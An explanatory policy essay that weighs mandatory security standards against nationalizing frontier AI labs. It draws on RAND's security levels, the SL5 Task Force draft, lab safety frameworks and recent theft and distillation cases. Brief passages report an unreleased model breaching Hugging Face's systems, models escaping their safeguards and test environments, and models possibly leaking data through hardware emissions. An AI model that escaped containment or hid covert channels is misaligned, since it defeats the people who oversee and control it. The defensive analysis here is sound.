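# Mandatory Security Standards for Frontier AI Labs as a Substitute for Nationalization

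## What is the security argument for nationalizing AI labs?

A handful of privately owned companies, known in AI policy as frontier labs, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence. In the United States, the most often mentioned are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Under nationalization, the state would take ownership of a lab, or of its most advanced work, and run it. Supporters give several reasons, including safety and the danger of leaving so much power with a few executives. The narrower security argument is that a private company cannot keep its models away from a foreign intelligence service but the state could, so the state should take over.

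A competing proposal, a security mandate, is meant to address the same worry about spies while keeping the labs private. The law would set binding standards for protecting the labs' models, research, buildings and staff, enforced through inspections and penalties. The state would also vet employees and lend the labs its counterintelligence services, the agencies that detect and disrupt foreign spying. Judging between the two proposals requires knowing what spies could steal.

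### What a thief would get

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, uses the term for every parameter that a model learns during training, the long computation that adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Nobody can work out the weights without repeating something like the whole process, but once they exist they are stored as a file.

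The size of that file is known for models whose makers release the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as a free download of 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews (2026), in *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重*. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours. The size does help the defender a little, since RAND counted it as an advantage that files this large are easier to watch than a short document.

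Making such a file costs far more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and work that led to no particular result, and a thief avoids all of these expenses. Spending has grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although labs use compute for more than training.

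A thief who has the weights needs comparatively little else. RAND listed computers to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Running a big model for millions of users takes a great many chips, but an intelligence service can do a lot with far fewer users.

A foreign state that stole a frontier model would gain its abilities without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. It would also save development time, which is what worries Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known statement of the security argument. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he conceded that stealing GPT-4, then a leading model, would not help China much. He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. China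 could use copies of it to develop better models, and an American lead of years might disappear.

Stolen weights give a thief this year's model but not the knowledge of how to build next year's. That knowledge, the algorithmic secrets, is a separate target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A spy who keeps a rival up to date with such methods therefore saves that rival a lot of hardware. Aschenbrenner forecast that an intact stock of secrets could be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and he thought protecting them was more urgent than protecting weights. It is also harder, because the secrets sit in code, documents and people's heads, and an engineer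 can reveal one in conversation.

### Ownership, control and the capacity to protect

The word "nationalization" covers three things that can exist separately. Ownership means holding the shares and taking the profit. Control is the power to decide what a lab trains, what it releases and who may use it. Security capacity is the means of keeping intelligence services out, such as guarded buildings, vetted staff and knowledge of how attackers work.

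The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the term "nationalization" obscures as much as it explains, and treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a range of government control. American law allows some control without seizure. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct the distribution of materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sketches how a president might use those powers to bring all frontier development into one project under direct state control, and to deny computers to any outside effort, without formally nationalizing the companies. Shareholders would still own the companies but would lose control over nearly all important decisions.

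| Arrangement | Owner | Who decides on training and release | Who provides security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab without a mandate | Investors | The company | The company |
| Security mandate | Investors | The company, within binding security rules | The company, under inspection and with state help |
| Soft nationalization | Investors | The company and the state, with the state's share growing | A mixture, increasingly the state |
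| Nationalization | The state | The state | The state |

Soft nationalization, the third row, is the gradual growth of state control through rules, contracts and oversight while the labs stay private. The Cairo Review considers it already under way in the United States. A security mandate can be one of those rules, so the boundary between the two is blurred. But a mandate alone is narrower, because it dictates only how a lab handles security and leaves decisions about the product to the company.

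### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the security argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier models have, or will soon have, great strategic value.
2. Capable foreign states will therefore try hard to steal them.
3. Private firms cannot stop those states, or will not bear the cost of doing so.
4. A project that the state owned would stop them.

If all four hold, a government that wants to keep the models at home has a reason to own the labs.

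The claim about strategic value is easier to defend than it was in 2024. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review notes reports by June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and a rival would want the model for the same purpose.

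There is also little doubt that China wants American AI capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction need not involve a break-in, because a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Arnold, whose proposal is discussed below, cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every twelve hours, though that figure covers every industry.

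The third premise, about the failure of private firms, combines a complaint about their incentives with one about their ability. Aschenbrenner described a tragedy of the commons in which a lab that accepts security measures that slow its research by a tenth falls behind its competitors, while the whole country benefits from the secrets it keeps. On ability, he pointed out that state hackers regularly get into Microsoft, which is richer and more experienced than any AI start-up. A company also has no authority to put its employees through a state-level investigation or threaten them with prison for leaking, and it knows far less than the NSA about how states attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, went further and asserted that China has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs. "Penetrated" can mean anything from recruiting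 one employee to copying all the weights. Even on the worst reading, the assertion is about labs that chose their own level of security.

The fourth premise, that a state project would succeed in stopping spies, gets the least support from the people who rely on it. Aschenbrenner admitted that the government's record is imperfect, and his own list of what spies have achieved includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, said more bluntly in a 2024 interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that most American national security agencies had also failed to prevent breaches. A state lab could still be much safer than a private one, but the premise should claim only that it would stop spies more often. The argument then depends on comparing the odds of theft from a state lab with the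 odds of theft from a private one.

### What the substitute has to deny

Supporters of a mandate can accept that the models are valuable, that thieves are determined to steal them, and that firms fail to protect them today. They dispute only that firms would inevitably keep failing if the law required better security and the government helped them achieve it. A legal requirement would address the concern about incentives because every lab would bear the same friction, so none would lose ground to a domestic competitor by being careful. Government help would address the concern that firms lack the ability to secure their models.

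That blocks the argument as it stands, because the third premise compares the wrong probabilities. The chance that a determined foreign state steals a lab's weights over some period is *p*(alone) for a private lab left to itself, *p*(mandate) for a private lab under a mandate with state help, and *p*(state) for a lab the state owns. Evidence that *p*(alone) is high and *p*(state) is low supports doing something, but it supports state ownership only if *p*(mandate) is also well above *p*(state).

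Suppose, hypothetically, that the risk of a security failure is 60 per cent with neither policy, 12 per cent under a mandate and 8 per cent under nationalization. Nationalization would cut the risk by 52 percentage points, but the mandate alone would cut it by 48, so ownership would account for only four. If the risk under the mandate were 40 per cent instead, ownership would account for 32 points and the mandate would look like a poor substitute. The mandate's supporters therefore have to show both that it would improve security and that ownership would add too little to justify a takeover.

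Most published estimates leave out the middle number. Aschenbrenner quoted an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could still probably steal the weights if it made them its top priority, and that getting the probability into single digits would take "more or less, a government project". This is one person's estimate of *p*(alone) and *p*(state), and "more or less" could include a private lab working closely with the intelligence agencies.

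### Who actually asks for ownership

Aschenbrenner, often presented as the champion of nationalization, predicts in his chapter *The Project* that some form of government project to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, will exist by 2027 or 2028. He argues that security alone is reason enough for one. But he writes that the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though it might. He expects a joint venture between the big cloud companies, the labs and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. In a footnote, he notes that private companies may build components of nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one, and calls his own plan "unprecedentedly privatized" by that standard.

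*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* is wrong about ownership when it credits him with calling for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history, but it is closer to the truth about control. A merged lab under a government chain of command would be private in much the same way as a lab in the Defense Production Act scenario. Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a forecast of what Washington will do, but he also calls the project the only sane option available, so it is fair to read him as an advocate.

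On security in particular, he asks for less. In a June 2024 podcast quoted in Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026), he said that, at minimum, intelligence agencies should "run security for these labs". A well-designed mandate could come close to that. In the passage on AI safety in *The Project*, he dismisses regulation because rule-making is too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. That objection may also apply to security rules, but he does not argue that it does.

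Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, is one advocate of mandatory security standards. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published on War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) agrees with Aschenbrenner that companies left to defend themselves against a determined state are likely to fail, and proposes regulating models by level of risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would face compulsory disclosure and safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for their most sensitive assets, including weights and new algorithms. High-risk models would require government-audited data centres, a classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets, federal clearance for staff, and continuing training against insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by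 people with legitimate access. The government would provide part of the money by co-investing in the labs.

All of this leaves the companies private. Arnold writes that a full programme on the lines of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, "may not be necessary". The hedge is warranted, because the article never compares an audited private lab with a state one. It relies on the precedent that the United States already takes such precautions with nuclear facilities and cyberweapons. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post, argues more broadly that governments have seldom needed to nationalize a technology on a large scale to keep secrets or stay ahead. One of its examples is electricity, which is a poor guide to guarding a file that can be copied in an afternoon. The wartime B-29 bomber, which Aschenbrenner himself brings up, is a better example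 because Boeing, a private company, built it in partnership with the military.

### A test for each protection

Aschenbrenner's and Arnold's security measures are very similar. Both want heavily guarded data centres, background checks on staff, strict secrecy around methods and close involvement of the intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner's list is stricter and includes computers cut off from outside networks, constant monitoring of researchers and repeated trial attacks by the NSA. The main difference between the two proposals is over the merger and the chain of command, neither of which is a security measure.

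One way to settle the matter is to ask, for each protection that would make theft harder, whether it depends on who owns the lab. An isolated network works the same way under any owner. A security clearance requires the state's authority, but the state can also clear a contractor's employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that some of the strictest measures for protecting algorithmic secrets might be out of reach without government assistance or involvement, but their finding is about labs' capacity and doesn't cover ownership.

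Other protections may depend more on who owns the lab. Private labs depend on selling access to their models, and RAND noted that constant availability online limits how far a developer can isolate the weights, "at least in the commercial context". A state that owned a lab could take its best model offline and absorb the loss. It could also order a private lab to take a model offline, but it might hesitate to make a company give up the revenue that pays for its next model, or the company might fight the order in court.

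## What would it take to stop a state from stealing a model?

How much protection a model needs depends on who is trying to steal it. In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and paired each class with a security level that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same classes in 2026 for algorithmic secrets.

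| Class | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less skill but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
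| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and tapped communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than the countries that run them. A leading cyber power can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year but mounts only a few at OC5. A lab at SL4 could expect to withstand such a state's routine operations but still lose its weights if the state made stealing them a top priority. The argument for nationalization assumes that China will make this a top priority, so SL5 is the relevant level here.

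RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about its four lower security levels. It says a system at a lower level "can likely thwart" the attackers it is designed to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the top operations.

The RAND team listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. It put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it blocks, then adjusted the results over several rounds of discussion. The levels therefore summarize the opinions of 32 interviewees, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

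### What each level adds

SL1 and SL2 require ordinary corporate security, done properly. At SL1 a company encrypts the weights, logs who opens them and requires more than a password to sign in. At SL2 it keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops and hires outsiders to try to break in. RAND excluded insiders from the threats SL2 covers, although it ranked them among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

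SL3 is meant to guard against insiders. Nobody may read the weights directly any more, including the researchers who work with them every day. They can use a few functions that the security team has checked, run their own code on a server that releases very little data, or work in a sealed room with no outside connection. RAND suggested that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. Some of its experts thought the number with any access also had to fall to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

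SL4 shifts trust from software to hardware, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. The weights sit on separate machines connected by cables that physically cannot carry much data, and phones stay outside. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience of state-level hacking, and it can veto product decisions. RAND also recommended confidential computing at this level, which keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of a chip.

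SL5 adds complete isolation from outside networks, physical protection equal to what the US government requires for its most restricted secrets, and hardware and software that come only from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counted a layer as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed.

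The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker. At the other, some claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the pessimists are right, the risk of theft stays high under both a mandate and state ownership, so security doesn't justify either one.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

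RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard, version 0.1, released in March 2026. Contributors include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, although being listed does not imply that they endorse the text.

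The partial draft consists of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, and mainly covers measures that a lab has to plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it chiefly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. At that point, they argue, a model's value comes increasingly from doing research inside the company and less from answering customers. Their network therefore has no part that the public can reach.

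If that assumption holds, a private lab has a commercial reason to keep its best model offline, and the pressure to sell access matters less than RAND feared. If the lab still needs revenue from customers to fund its next training run, an SL5 mandate would force it to give up some of that revenue or run another copy of the model somewhere less secure. RAND exempted models in public use from complete isolation and called for more research on how to serve customers at SL5.

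### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The first barrier is an air gap, meaning that the network on which the lab develops, trains and uses its protected models has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so a hacker abroad has no direct route in. Air gaps have failed before, and RAND's list of attacks includes getting into isolated networks, so the lab has to design its other measures as if someone were already inside.

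The network can cover several sites, including an office in San Francisco and a distant data centre. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so a flaw or back door in one does not expose the data.

Within this network, the weights stay in weight enclaves, each inside a single building. All work that requires the weights happens there, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings. Every extra program in an enclave gives an attacker another possible way to reach the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues allow only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers therefore cannot try out code in an enclave as they write it. AI-designed experiments run on confined machines elsewhere in the network, where rapid trial and error is still possible.

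### How slow does the connection have to be?

An enclave still has to send out answers and results, and a thief inside could try to send the weights by the same route. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that limits how much data can leave per second, whatever the software does. The limit works even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the theft.

Stealing a full copy of a 2-terabyte model, for example, would take about 5.6 hours at 100 megabytes a second and about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

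A theft lasting 23 days could easily go unnoticed, since RAND noted that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. The thief also may not need the full 2 terabytes. If the lab stores each weight in 16 bits, a cruder version with 4 bits per weight still performs decently. Many models also use only some of their weights for any one answer, and RAND warned that perhaps a quarter of such a model could be dangerous. Together, these two reductions would cut the theft to a sixteenth of the full size, or 125 gigabytes. The table covers both sizes at the two speeds above and under the limits that RAND suggested.

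| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Reduced copy, 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 40 months | 2.5 months |
| 5 per cent of the model's size a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 15 months |

A lab at SL5 has to meet both the SL4 and SL5 figures, even though the SL5 one looks looser. The yearly percentage covers network connections, and the monthly figure covers everything that leaves, including disks and paper.

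RAND advised labs to assume that the part worth stealing is at least ten times smaller than the stored file, but the reduction varies by model. Kimi K3's published size works out to between four and five bits per parameter, so a thief could not compress it much further by using fewer bits per parameter. Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a threshold and list it among their open questions.

A strict limit also restricts what the lab can do with the model. One megabyte a second carries roughly 160,000 English words, which is plenty for a research staff. Five per cent of 2 terabytes a year comes to about 3 kilobytes a second, or some 500 words a second shared among all users. That is too little for a popular chatbot, but a small group could work with it if the model's output left out its reasoning and gave only conclusions, one of the ways to save bandwidth that Thiergart and colleagues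 suggest. RAND's experts argued heatedly over the idea. Some called it an incredibly useful protection that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others called it both ineffective and crippling.

The method also depends on models being far larger than the outputs people want from them. If a dangerous model fits into a few gigabytes, a limit strict enough to prevent its theft would also block almost all other outgoing data.

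### Buildings

A spy who cannot get in through the network can try to measure a computer's radio emissions and power use from outside, since both can reveal the data it is processing. Thiergart and colleagues base their buildings on Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US standard for rooms in which agencies handle their most restricted intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles sound and blocks radio signals, and the rooms have no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how secret material is stored in the room.

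Racks that process protected models also get their own shielding. The specification calls for a reduction of 100 decibels across most radio frequencies, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. One reason for such heavy shielding is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. The Task Force has not yet decided whether every rack needs the full reduction.

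A lab cannot add most of this to a finished data centre at short notice. The shell, the shielding and the power supply have to be in the architect's plans, and the site affects how many fences and checkpoints can surround the building.

### Chips

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. An attacker who takes over an ordinary server's main computer may then be able to read them from the memory of its AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that block the main computer's access to that memory. Each chip would decrypt the weights internally, encrypt the data it sends to neighbouring chips, run only programs with a valid signature, and detect attempts to open or alter it.

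The chips on sale in March 2026 fell short of this. The memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators relied on a secure area in the main processor, and manufacturers did not claim that commercial designs could withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip. Manufacturers have to include such features in a chip's design before finalizing it, so a lab must request them years before delivery.

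Even a chip with all these features could leak the weights if an attacker chained together many small, permitted operations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible remedies. The chip could check that operations run only in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does, or the lab could bundle operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks the weights. They are unsure whether either would be practical for real training and research.

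### People and suppliers

Some employees need extensive access to the weights, and any of them might be working for someone else. The draft therefore calls for two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on a protected model, and for two to be present whenever anyone is in a protected area. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit two insiders who can arrange to work together. Thiergart and colleagues consider the two-person rule especially important because a private company's background checks can uncover only limited information, even under the five tiers of staff vetting they propose.

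Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because someone who alters a chip at the factory can bypass every protection that depends on it. Labs would keep a register of suppliers, pass their security rules down to subcontractors, and examine important parts with X-rays and electrical tests. They would also buy from several sources where possible, though according to the draft, some markets offer little choice.

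Labs would need to be similarly suspicious of training data, because someone could plant text or code on the internet that makes a model misbehave after training on it, or that hijacks a model reading it later. Labs would keep all outside material in a separate area until software had screened it, and people would review whatever the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's screening methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attack.

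### What SL5 costs in research and training

Labs that train one model across several sites may face the greatest burden. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and an update can be as large as the model. Under a limit of 1 megabyte a second, one 2-terabyte exchange would take 23 days, the same as a theft. The draft also bans direct network connections between enclaves and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks.

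Carrying disks between sites moves data faster than one might expect, since a daily delivery of 2 terabytes averages 23 megabytes a second. But the sites would exchange results only once a day, and most current training methods require far more frequent exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchange by disk only as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and they acknowledge that training across sites may prove infeasible. A lab could avoid the problem by training at a single site, if it could find one with enough land and electricity.

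Researchers would also lose time each day. RAND pointed out that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give the user full access to the weights, which breaks the rules at SL3 and above. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights would wait at least 24 hours to give several people a chance to object. Either a mandate or nationalization would impose these delays on American labs but not on Chinese ones.

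A limit measured in megabytes does not protect algorithmic secrets, which need much stricter rules. For the highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, on-site living quarters and restrictions on travel. Nobody could work on two of the most sensitive projects at once, which is a drawback in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. A lab might reasonably build SL5 enclaves for its weights and accept weaker protection for its algorithmic secrets.

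### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The Task Force wants labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but not necessarily operating under it. Labs would have the buildings, chips and procedures ready, so that they could switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The Task Force's own evidence suggests this security could come too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. On the faster of those estimates, the model most worth stealing would arrive in 2027, before the security needed to protect it is in place.

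The six months it takes to switch are also a risk. If a lab starts switching only once it has such a model, the model has weaker defences during that time, and a thief needs to copy it only once. A mandate could require labs to start earlier, for instance when they begin a training run that might produce such a model.

A state project would face much the same timeline, because it would need the same shielded buildings and the same features that current chips lack. Nationalizing the labs in 2027 would therefore not by itself bring SL5 any closer. The case for starting now holds under either policy, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there.

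### What money can buy and what nobody has solved

Most of the draft requires expensive but familiar engineering. Governments have built shielded rooms for decades, and companies already sell encryption devices of the required grade. A firm with enough money and several years' notice could acquire both, hire the security team, and accept the slower research. The accelerators are less certain, because a lab has to persuade a manufacturer to redesign its product, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

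Some of the better equipment is available only to the government and its suppliers. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the commercial one in the draft, and government contractors may use them. The Trusted Foundry programme, a government scheme for obtaining chips from vetted manufacturers, is also open to companies with government contracts. A private lab would need a government contract to use either, but it would not need to be nationalized.

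The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that gives compared with government approval. Here too, the government could send inspectors without taking over the company. Vetting is harder because the draft leaves open whether any private vetting system could be good enough against an OC5 attacker.

Several problems remain unsolved for governments and private labs alike. Nobody can reliably detect malicious material in training data, and a government lab that trained on the internet would take in the same poisoned pages as a private one. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether even a chain of approved encryption devices can protect a long-distance link against the best state attackers. There is also no established way to serve a model to millions of people at SL5, though a state could avoid that problem by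 taking its model offline.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth, which suggests that both still need work, though RAND recommended them in 2024. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from several of the recommendations, as they disclose. That commercial interest does not obviously explain the top item, a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence might persuade a rival not to spend $1 billion and several years on the attempt, and the government could pursue it whoever owned the labs.

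## How are AI capabilities leaking now, and which leaks could better security stop?

The buildings and chips that SL5 requires are still years away. Until they exist, or a law requires more, a frontier lab largely chooses its own level of protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of AI were still voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe the precautions a developer plans to take, including against theft, as its models become more dangerous.

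### What the labs promise, and against whom

Anthropic has said openly in its framework which attackers it does not expect to stop. The company designed its main set of protections, called ASL-3, to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It did not design them to stop some insiders or state hackers who target Anthropic specifically with new methods. A May 2025 revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, whereas the earlier wording had excluded state-compromised insiders only if they were highly sophisticated (Anthropic, 2026). Employees who secretly work for a foreign intelligence service are among the thieves that supporters of nationalization worry about most.

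Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams. But Anthropic addresses the SL4 recommendation to the whole industry and writes that it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

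Anthropic is describing the same tragedy of the commons as Aschenbrenner, and it is one of the companies caught in it. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, which is closer to a mandate than to state ownership. Even the recommendation is one level below SL5. Anthropic promises research on defending against the strongest attackers, through "moonshot" security projects that it had launched by April 2026.

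Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also uses RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could help people build biological weapons and SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind, too, warned that one company's precautions lose much of their value if the rest of the field does not match them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, ties the company's precautions to two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends what counts as sufficient, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. A second document, added in May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI,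 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the original framework because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Outside assessors have given these documents low marks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices of every rival would have scored only 54 per cent. The frameworks often used vague phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, and some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. The scores cover all of risk management, not just security, and they assess only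 what companies wrote down, so a lab may protect its weights better or worse than its score suggests.

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic was falling short of even its narrower promise. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic could withstand such companies, but inspectors could check if the government made security standards mandatory and enforced them with inspections.

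### What thieves have taken so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case in which someone had stolen a model's weights. The best-documented incidents since then do not include one either. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a successful spy has reason to keep quiet and a lab that discovers a theft may not announce it.

The clearest proven theft took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. According to the US Justice Department, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The trade secrets covered the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large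 models. The charges did not involve model weights.

Google has much more security experience than any AI start-up, and Ding still took files for about a year. The theft was unsophisticated by RAND's standards, and even a mandate set at SL3 would target this kind of theft.

Other incidents vary widely in seriousness:

- In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. If the allegation is true, the secrets went to an American competitor.
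- In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company that worked for OpenAI, obtained names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. OpenAI said that the intruder got no conversations, passwords or payment details.
- At the end of March 2026 source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that the code included a routine for poisoning models that try to copy the product. The leak therefore exposed one of Anthropic's defences, though not its weights.
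- In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron breached OpenAI. Whatever the firm reached, an intelligence service could spend far more on the same target.

In one recent incident, an unreleased OpenAI model, not a human thief, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios reported that other frontier labs had also seen models escape their safeguards and test environments. A security standard written only to stop spies would not address this danger, although limiting the data that can leave a weight enclave helps against both spies and escaping models.

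The labs are also becoming more valuable targets. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, pointed out that companies such as Anthropic now hold records of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. A spy could use those records without running the model. Lohn also expects hackers to be able to steal more of a company's practical know-how, because AI agents work better when engineers write down what they used to keep in their heads.

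### How distillation works

No one has shown that any of these incidents gave a Chinese company as much material as asking American models questions did. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger "teacher" model, discards the bad ones and trains a "student" model to produce the rest. In the original form of the technique, the student learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A customer usually sees only the words the teacher produced, which carry less information, but enough of them can still improve a student a great deal.

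Training a model on another model's answers can take little material. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and building 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

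Distillation is often legitimate. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones, as Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee, and academics distil commercial models for research. The objection is to companies that distil models to build a competitor, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict, and that hide who they are to keep their access.

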